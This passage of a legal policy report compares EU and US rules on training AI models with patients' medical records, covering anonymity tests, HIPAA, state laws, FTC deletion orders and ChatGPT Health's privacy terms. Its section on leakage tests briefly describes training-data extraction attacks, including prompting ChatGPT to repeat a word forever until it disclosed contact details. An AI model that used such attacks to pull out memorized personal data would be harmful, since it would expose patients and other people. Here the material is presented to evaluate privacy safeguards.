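The developer has to document why its model passes. The Board lists evidence such as how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether it used privacy techniques in training, and how well the model withstood attacks, including membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training records. Researchers have run the same kinds of attacks on medical models. The Yale model that repeated 901 names from its training notes would clearly fail. The model that Stibbe and colleagues trained on coded records has a much better case, but the Board set no numerical limit, so a regulator would have to decide whether slight memorization is "insignificant".

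Whether a model is anonymous also depends on how widely the developer distributes it. The same model might be anonymous if a few hospitals could only query it on Hüftwerk's servers, but personal data if Hüftwerk published the parameters.

The Opinion also covers models trained on unlawfully processed data. If the model still contains personal data, the original violation can make its later use unlawful, and a company that acquires the model should check how the developer trained it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, even though the training broke the law. Regulators can still punish the original violation and order the developer to delete the dataset or the model itself. However, a company that trains unlawfully but prevents memorization may be able to keep its product, which is an uncomfortable result for patients who object to a project's purpose rather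 than to the risk of leaks.

The Board did not analyze the special rules for health data or the principle of purpose limitation, so its Opinion leaves open some of the most important questions about medical records.

### EDPS v SRB

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on the kind of data that go into such models. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which did not have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

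The Court held that pseudonymized data are not always personal data for everyone. If a recipient has no reasonable way to identify the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the duty to inform people arises when an organization collects their data, and the Court judged it from that organization's position. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

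A European hospital that removes names from records before sending them to an AI company must therefore still tell patients which company, or what kind of company, will get them. The AI company, however, may be able to argue that the GDPR does not apply to its copy. That argument is weak under the EHDS, which makes the company a controller of the pseudonymized records it uses in the secure environment, but it could be important for agreements outside that system.

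### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would have changed the GDPR's definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for an organization merely because somebody else could identify the person. Another, Article 41a, would have let the Commission help decide when pseudonymized data stop being personal.

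Data protection authorities opposed both. They argued that a definition should state what personal data are, not what they are not, and that the Commission should not decide how far the law reaches, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) disagreed, arguing that regulators resist the idea that "personal data" has meaningful limits, so it made sense to give the job of interpretation to a different body.

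The member states sided with the authorities. The Council of the EU announced their position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymization. If it becomes law, the situation will stay the same for hospitals that hold the key to coded records.

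The provisions on AI are more contentious. The Council's text would let companies rely on "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's ordinary lawful bases, when they develop or operate AI. The campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" and argues in *AI* (2026) that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful without consent. It says the safeguards the Council added, such as the right to object, already apply to companies.

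That criticism is stronger for chat logs and social media posts than for hospital records, because health data also require an Article 9 condition, which legitimate interest would not supply. The Commission proposed a new Article 9 condition for AI, but it was meant for sensitive data that turn up incidentally in a training set. It would be unlikely to cover a developer that deliberately collects millions of medical records. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* notes that the data protection authorities wanted the condition's scope made clearer. A version from earlier in 2026 would also have excluded data that people type into an AI system, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

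None of this is law yet. The Council cannot negotiate a final text until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, which it had not done by late October. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

### What has changed in HIPAA

American health authorities have not created a separate HIPAA rule for AI training, so a hospital or its contractor must rely on the existing permissions. The rule that HHS issued in November 2026 developed from a 2021 proposal that did not address training.

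HHS has addressed AI only peripherally. In January 2025 it proposed stronger security requirements and explained that identifiable health information in a hospital's training data is protected like any other electronic health information. A hospital would therefore have to include the training set, and the model if it contains such information, in its security risk assessment, but the proposal does not address consent.

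A separate HHS rule from 2024 requires makers of certified record systems to give hospitals information about the predictive tools they supply, including the data used in training. The information could help a hospital judge whether a model suits its patients, but the rule does not require anyone to inform the people whose records were used to train the model. In December 2025 HHS proposed dropping these requirements to reduce the burden on developers.

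### California's contract law and other state rules

HIPAA does not prohibit buyers of de-identified records from re-identifying the patients. California closed part of this gap in 2020 with AB 713, which bans anyone from re-identifying patient data that was de-identified under HIPAA, with exceptions for purposes such as treatment, public health, some research and authorized tests of the de-identification.

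AB 713 also regulates contracts to sell or license de-identified patient data if one party lives or does business in California. The contract must state that the data came from patients, ban re-identification, and forbid the recipient to pass the data on unless the next recipient accepts restrictions at least as strict. A business that sells or discloses such data must say so in its privacy policy and identify which of HIPAA's two de-identification tests it used.

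If Ruth's records came from a Los Angeles hospital, these terms would bind a company training on them even if the records had been sold several times. But she would have no right to refuse, and nobody would have to tell her which company had bought them. The notice requirement generally covers only for-profit businesses, which leaves out many hospitals. AB 713 also has no provision on whether a model trained on the data counts as the data, so a company could argue that it may sell the model without passing on the restrictions, as long as the model doesn't reveal patients' records.

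State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July, according to Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026). The article's examples, such as the accuracy of sepsis warnings and a Utah trial of AI for renewing prescriptions, concern tools used in care. A law that requires a doctor to review an AI system's decision does not limit whose records a developer can use to build the system.

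Three laws from 2025 come closer to the question of training, but each covers only a small part of it:

| State law | What it requires | Why it does little for hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's SB 1295 | Companies must disclose in their privacy notices whether they use or sell personal data to train large language models | It exempts health information protected by HIPAA |
| Texas's SB 1188 | Health care organizations must keep electronic health records in the United States | It controls where the records are, not whether someone trains on them |
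| Utah's HB 452 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots may not sell or share users' health information or messages, with some exceptions | It covers chatbot users, not patients' charts |

California also requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. No state appears to have passed a general law requiring hospitals to ask patients before letting companies train AI on their de-identified records.

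### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has the strongest American remedy for wrongful training. When a company obtains data illegally, the agency can seek an order to delete the data and any models built with them. Deleting only the data would let the company keep most of what it gained.

In 2021 the FTC used this remedy against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained face-recognition software on customers' pictures. The agency alleged that the company had misled some users about whether the feature was on by default and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum agreed to delete the photos and the algorithms it had developed from them.

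WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-loss app called Kurbo for children as young as eight, which collected health data such as their weight, food and physical activity. In 2022, the US government alleged that the company had violated the federal law on children's online privacy by failing to properly notify parents or get their permission. WW paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to delete the data it had collected illegally and any algorithms derived from them.

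The FTC could use the same approach against a medical software company that promised hospitals it would not train on recorded visits and then did. The agency could not easily do the same to most hospitals, because its main powers generally do not extend to nonprofits. Everalbum and WW both settled, so neither case tested how a court would treat a company that fought the order, or one that had wrongly obtained only a small part of a large model's training data.

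Deletion also requires a violation. If a contractor lawfully trained a model on de-identified records, the FTC would have no reason to act just because patients were surprised.

### Who decides, who is told and what happens afterwards

The two systems differ most when an outside company wants to train a commercial model on records without names.

| | European Union, under the EHDS | United States, with de-identified records |
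|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A national body | The hospital, or a contractor with its permission |
| Whether the hospital can refuse | Generally not, once the body issues a permit | Yes |
| What the patient can do | Opt out of later permits | Nothing, unless the hospital or a state law offers a choice |
| Who is told | The public, through published applications and permits | Often nobody outside the agreement |
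| What the hospital can charge | Its costs | Any price |
| After misuse | Large fines, loss of the permit and claims for compensation | A contract claim by the hospital, state penalties, or FTC action against a company |

The European system gives patients more power and hospitals less. The Mayo Clinic can reject a developer whose plans it distrusts, whereas a hospital in Cork would have to supply records to any company with a valid permit. The hospital could not sell one company exclusive access, but patients would depend on how carefully a national body reads each application. The dispute over England's Foresight model began because a committee had approved a use that family doctors thought the original permission did not cover. An EHDS body could make a similar mistake, but it would have to publish the permit, so doctors and patients could object before training was finished.

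European and American law also treat stolen data differently. In Europe, a company that loses personal data must usually tell the regulator within 72 hours, and must inform the people affected if the risk to them is high. If it cannot contact them individually, it can make a public announcement. HIPAA requires a hospital to notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach, but this duty does not cover de-identified data. If a thief copied Ruth's de-identified record from an American AI company and worked out who she was, HIPAA would not require the company to tell her, and the company might have no way to identify her.

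## Frontier models and clinical records

HIPAA protects a medical record only while certain organizations hold it. If a patient sends her own copy to a chatbot company, that company can mostly set its own rules for training models on it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, loosened its rules in November 2026, four months after it began letting adults across the United States connect their records.

Hospitals and their staff also send records to the developers of frontier models, and developers can buy datasets. The legal protection depends on how the developer gets the records.

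| How the record arrives | Who decides | Does HIPAA cover the developer's copy? | Can the developer train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient connects it to a chatbot | The patient | No | OpenAI may train on conversations about it, depending on the patient's settings |
| The hospital buys access to a model | The hospital | Yes | Only if HIPAA and the contract allow it |
| The developer buys de-identified records | The hospital or a data broker | No | Yes, within the terms of the sale |
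| An employee enters it without permission | The employee | Only if the developer has a HIPAA contract with the hospital | It depends on the tool and the account's settings |

### Records that patients connect

OpenAI first offered ChatGPT Health to a small group of users in January 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space with its own files and memories. The hospital data came from b.well, a company that runs a network for retrieving Americans' health records. Health information could not pass from this space into a user's other chats, and OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on conversations there.

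People with access to the separate space held more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). So when the company opened the service to American adults on 23 July, it let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation. It still promised not to train on conversations that used the records, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose".

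OpenAI's help page for the service, *Health in ChatGPT*, still included that promise in early November, but the company then replaced it. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, conversations that refer to connected records "may be used to improve our models depending on your ChatGPT settings". The same applies to content derived from the records.

| | January 2026 | July 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
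|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the connected records | No | No | No |
| Training on conversations that use them | No | No, whatever the user's setting | Yes, if the user's setting allows it |
| Where ChatGPT can use the records | In a separate space | In any conversation | In any conversation |
| Permission to use them in an answer | Automatic within the space | ChatGPT asks first by default | Follows the user's general plugin setting by default |

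A conversation about a medical record can contain nearly the same information as the record itself. Suppose Ruth Calder connects her hospital records to ChatGPT and asks for a timeline of her broken hip. ChatGPT lists the date of her fall, the operation, the hemoglobin result and the blood thinner. OpenAI may train on this timeline, although it will not train on the hospital's file. People are likely to use the service this way. In its July announcement, OpenAI quoted an early user who had turned a scattered medical history into "a clear timeline".

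Ruth can prevent this by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", according to the current version of OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. The same setting governs her other chats, so she cannot let OpenAI train on her chats about recipes but not on her health information. She still has more choice than she would over Epic's Cosmos database.

OpenAI says the change is meant to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". This is plausible, because hospital records rarely contain the questions patients ask afterwards or show which explanations confused them. The notice does not specify whether the change covers conversations from before 19 November. People who connected their records in July had been told that the training setting would not matter, so some may have left it on. The FTC warned in 2024 that it could be unfair or deceptive for a company to quietly or retroactively loosen its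 privacy terms to train AI. Whether that warning applies here depends partly on what OpenAI told its users and how it treats their older conversations.

If Ruth disconnects her hospital, OpenAI will delete the synced data within 30 days. Anything already in her chats remains until she deletes it, and the company does not promise to remove it from a model trained on it.

Other developers offer similar services. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* discusses ChatGPT Health alongside a health product for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. When Anthropic launched its product in January 2026, it said that it did not train models on users' health data. The network b.well also supplies Google's health AI work and Perplexity Health, according to Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected*. A patient who tries two chatbots could have copies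 of the same record under two sets of terms, and either set may change.

### Why HIPAA stops applying

HIPAA binds care providers, insurers and their contractors, so information can lose its protection when someone else receives it. Patients have a right to their records and can tell a hospital to send a copy to an app. HHS says HIPAA no longer protects that copy once the app has it, unless the app's maker is working for the hospital. Ruth's hospital must still protect its own copy, but it is not responsible for what OpenAI does with hers. OpenAI says on its help page that the consumer service "does not offer a Business Associate Agreement".

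Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that each company therefore sets its own rules for health data. An article excerpted by the Electronic Privacy Information Center in *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) warned in July that OpenAI could change its terms at any time, and OpenAI changed them less than four months later.

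OpenAI's terms do not "entirely" govern the data, contrary to what the same article claims. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some of the information may fall under health privacy laws in Washington State and Nevada. Washington's law generally requires opt-in consent before a company collects health data for purposes beyond the service a person requested. A training setting that is on until the user turns it off may not meet that standard. The FTC can also act if OpenAI breaks its promises, and a separate federal rule requires companies that keep personal health records outside HIPAA to report breaches.

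These laws still protect records from being used for training less than HIPAA does. HIPAA forbids any use of identifiable records that it does not specifically permit, whereas the FTC usually has to show that a company deceived people or treated them unfairly.

### What hospitals and developers buy

OpenAI sells hospitals a different product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, and will sign a HIPAA contract for it. In September 2026 it announced tools that let health care organizations connect ChatGPT to authorized patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). These include a link to Epic's record system (Bruce, 2026, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*). In November the company added agents that can operate hospital software, according to OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*.

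OpenAI's general policy is not to train on business customers' data unless they agree. Ruth's record could reach the company twice, under different rules. If her doctor asks ChatGPT for Healthcare to summarize her hospital stay, the summary is protected health information and OpenAI is a business associate. HIPAA does not apply if Ruth asks the consumer version for the same summary, and OpenAI may train on the answer.

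If a hospital's contract allowed OpenAI to de-identify records for its own use, the company could then train on them, as record and scribe companies can under similar clauses. Such contracts are rarely public, so patients usually cannot find out whether their hospital has agreed to this.

Developers can also buy or license de-identified records from hospitals and data brokers. Patients know least about this route, because HIPAA does not require anyone to tell them about the sale. It is hard to find out how much frontier developers use it. When OpenAI asked for outside datasets in 2023, it said it was not seeking sensitive or personal information, though a developer could argue that properly de-identified records are neither.

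Some new companies are more open about wanting such data, but not about where it comes from. Ortet, a laboratory led by the AI researcher Kyunghyun Cho, launched in September 2026 with a $500 million commitment to train health models from scratch. Pennic (2026), in *Ortet Launches with $500M from Thoreau to Build Frontier AI Lab*, reports that Ortet plans to combine patients' biological, clinical, operational and financial information, and to use "proprietary data networks". Patients would need to know which hospitals or brokers belong to those networks before they could object.

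### Records that staff enter without permission

On 6 September 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York learned that people doing radiology research had put patients' information into AI tools without the patients' permission, breaking the institution's privacy policies. According to *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026), the data included medical record numbers, dates and times of service, diagnoses, treatment plans and clinicians' names, but not patients' names, addresses or Social Security numbers.

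Removing the names was not enough because the data still contained medical record numbers, which HIPAA's Safe Harbor test and its definition of a limited data set both require removing. An outsider could do little with those numbers without the hospital's index, so the risk of a stranger identifying someone was probably low. The more serious failure was that researchers sent the data to outside tools before anyone checked whether they were allowed to.

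Weill Cornell published a notice on 5 November, 60 days after the discovery, the longest HIPAA lets a hospital wait before telling patients about a breach. It reported no sign of misuse, suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted. Deletion would not undo any training a developer had already done on the data.

In a similar incident, Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients in October after a worker uploaded their data to an AI tool that the institution had not approved (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). It offered credit monitoring, which can help against identity theft but has no effect on what a model may have learned.

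Both institutions found out, investigated and told patients. Someone who pastes a friend's test results into a chatbot has no duty to do the same, and the friend may never know.

### Purpose limits and secure environments

Medical records are a small part of the data that frontier developers could use. The developers also train on web pages, books, code and users' chats, much of which describes identifiable people. Some of the rules that hospitals and health services follow could apply to this material too.

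A purpose-bound license lets a recipient use data only for listed purposes. English family doctors had supplied records for COVID-19 research, and that limit gave them grounds to challenge the Foresight model. OpenAI's July promise set a similar limit for four months, allowing the company to use records to answer patients but not to train models. The doctors controlled the original records and could complain to a regulator about a condition attached to them. ChatGPT's users can change their settings or leave, but they cannot hold OpenAI to its old terms for future conversations.

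Some licenses for medical data already restrict what reaches frontier developers. PhysioNet, which distributes the MIMIC-IV hospital records used in many of the memorization tests, warned researchers in 2023 that its agreement forbids sending the data to services such as ChatGPT. PhysioNet can withdraw access from anyone it catches breaking this rule, but much of the data's protection depends on researchers obeying it.

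A secure data environment relies less on trust. NHS England could stop work on Foresight in a day because it controlled the computers that held the records and the model. Frontier developers guard their training computers closely, but they own them, so no outside custodian can cut off their access to the data. A publisher could in principle let a developer train on its archive inside a system the publisher controlled. This would be hard to do when training a single model on thousands of sources at once, and it would not help with web pages the developer has already copied.

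ChatGPT Health originally had a separate space that gave users some of the same protection by keeping health information out of other chats. The space was short-lived, which suggests that people will not reliably use a protected space if the ordinary one is more convenient.

### Opting out before training

England's National Data Opt-Out did not keep patients' hospital records out of Foresight. An opt-out can fail because of an exception or because too few people know about it. Even when it works, whether records are included depends largely on the default, as in the South Australian trial with children's vaccination records.

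Chatbots' training settings probably work in much the same way. If a setting is on by default, most conversations will stay in the training data, including those of people who would have refused if asked. OpenAI has not published how many users turn the setting off, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Meta's use of public posts in Europe is the largest comparable case outside medicine. In 2025 it told European Facebook and Instagram users that it would train AI on adults' public posts and comments, and gave them a form to object before training began on 27 May. It had delayed the plan for almost a year after Ireland's data protection authority raised concerns. A German consumer group tried to stop the training, but a court in Cologne refused, accepting that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts.

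This was better than how the Royal Free's patients were treated, because Meta announced the plan and people could object in time. But an objection covers the posts of the person who makes it. If Ruth lived in Cork and her sister Joan wrote publicly on Facebook about Ruth's broken hip, Ruth's objection would not reliably keep Joan's post out of the training data. A hospital can find and remove one patient's chart much more easily than Meta can find everything its users have written about her.

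### Leakage tests before release

Tests for memorization work well on both clinical and general-purpose models, because they do not depend on where the training data came from. Researchers at Yale used one to show that a model trained on inpatient notes repeated hundreds of names. Google ran a similar test on Gemma 3, a family of general-purpose models that anyone can download. According to its 2025 report on the models, Google gave them 50 tokens of training text and checked whether they continued it word for word. Software then searched the copied passages for personal information and found none.

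This is useful evidence, but the prompts may have been too short. The Yale model copied long passages far more often when it received 500 tokens of a record than when it received 50. Testers can also miss memorized text if they don't think of the right attack. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to output training text, including real people's contact details, by asking it to repeat a word forever.

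OpenAI said in January 2026 that it trains its models not to retain personal information from chats. This claim would be easier to judge if the company published how often its models repeat such information under a standard set of attacks. Frontier models have one advantage over the Yale model. A single chat makes up a far smaller share of their training data and may be used only once, whereas the Yale model was trained several times on the same small set of records.

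### Publishing the sources

Publicity has often helped patients more than their hospitals' privacy notices have. Australia's privacy regulator looked into I-MED only after journalists revealed what it had done with patients' scans. Two recent laws require developers to publish some information about their training data, even if no journalist has investigated.

California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate amount of data, whether they bought or licensed any of it, and whether it contains personal information. A developer that trained on millions of de-identified medical records could truthfully say that they contain no personal information, because California's definition excludes de-identified data. The developer would probably still have to mention the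 dataset, but perhaps only in general terms.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, they must name large public datasets and list the most heavily scraped web domains, generally the top 10% by amount of content. A small forum for people with a rare disease would probably go unlisted. Developers need only give a general description of private datasets that are not publicly known, but they must state whether they used data from their users. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

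Neither law gives people a right to refuse, and there is little evidence so far that either has changed what developers collect. Large developers' early statements under California's AB 2013 were brief and general. xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it forced companies to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend it.

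The permits that the European Health Data Space will publish should be much more useful than the AI Act's summary, because they will identify a purpose and appear before the company gets the records. The summary appears once the model is on sale, when an objection can at most affect the next model.

### Ordering a company to delete a model

No regulator or court ordered anyone to delete a model in the disputes over the Royal Free, the University of Chicago or I-MED. The closest health case involved the weight-loss app Kurbo, whose owner agreed to destroy algorithms built on children's data.

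Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, is seeking something similar from OpenAI in a lawsuit he filed in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, the day before Health in ChatGPT launched. He alleges that ChatGPT played down his dizziness and swings in blood pressure, and that he put off treatment for about six weeks before nearly dying of a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026), he wants the court to make OpenAI withdraw the GPT-4o model, delete related training data and suspend its health service until an independent audit finds it safe. OpenAI denies the allegations and says ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

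Winters's case is about bad advice, not the misuse of his records, so it is an imperfect test of the remedy. It does show how much more disruptive a deletion order would be here than it was for Kurbo, whose algorithms served one app. Hundreds of millions of people may use a frontier model. A court that found a violation affecting a tiny fraction of the training data might well think it excessive to destroy the whole model. It could instead order the company to leave the data out of the next version, but the company would then keep what it had already gained.

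### Where the comparison breaks down

A hospital knows whose records it holds, owes those patients duties and can refuse to share the records. Often nobody has that role for a scraped web page. The site's owner may not have written the page, the writer may be describing someone else, and the developer may have copied it from a third organization's archive. None of them has a list of the people the page mentions, so none of them can notify those people. Chats and connected records are much more like hospital records in this respect, because the developer knows whose account they came from. OpenAI could ask each user before training on a conversation about a medical record, just as a hospital could ask each patient.

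The European Health Data Space will require a company to name the purpose of its project, but a general-purpose model has many uses. The same model may explain a blood test to a patient and help an insurer draft a letter refusing to cover her rehabilitation. A permit for "training a general-purpose model" would therefore restrict almost nothing. Medical models are starting to raise the same problem, as Foresight's aim of "a single model for all diseases" suggests. Limits on how people use a finished model may be more practical than limits on why a developer trained it.

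NHS England could shut off Foresight because the model never left its system. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or parameters, anyone can copy them, so a later opt-out, leakage test or deletion order won't reach every copy. This is a good reason to require stricter tests before a developer releases weights than before it offers a model only through its own servers, where it can at least block newly discovered attacks.

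### The case against copying medical rules

Some critics think medical privacy rules are a poor model even for medicine. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded in 2009 that HIPAA's Privacy Rule impeded research and did not protect privacy as well as it should. Finland's slow permits support the complaint about research, and companies using the European Health Data Space will also have to wait months for records.

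A frontier developer that needed a similar permit for each of its sources might never finish collecting the permits. The delay would also harm patients. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, according to OpenAI, and many of them would get worse answers from a model trained on less data. Critics can point to Foresight, which is still on hold although nobody has reported a leak. If the model could have predicted heart attacks, some people may have lost a chance to prevent one.

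This is a strong argument against requiring a permit for every dataset, but a weaker one against the other rules. A developer can test for leaks while it runs its other safety checks, and it should already know where it got its data. Asking users before training on their health conversations would leave the developer with fewer conversations to train on, but would not delay a release. Foresight is also a doubtful example of rules causing delay. Its long pause began after a committee approved the project without an independent review, which might have settled the doctors' objections in 2023.

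The critics have a better point about hospital staff. If a hospital takes a year to approve a useful AI tool, some employees will use an unapproved one. A hospital that quickly provides a tool under a HIPAA contract, with no right for the vendor to train on the records, may protect its patients better than one that only forbids unapproved tools.
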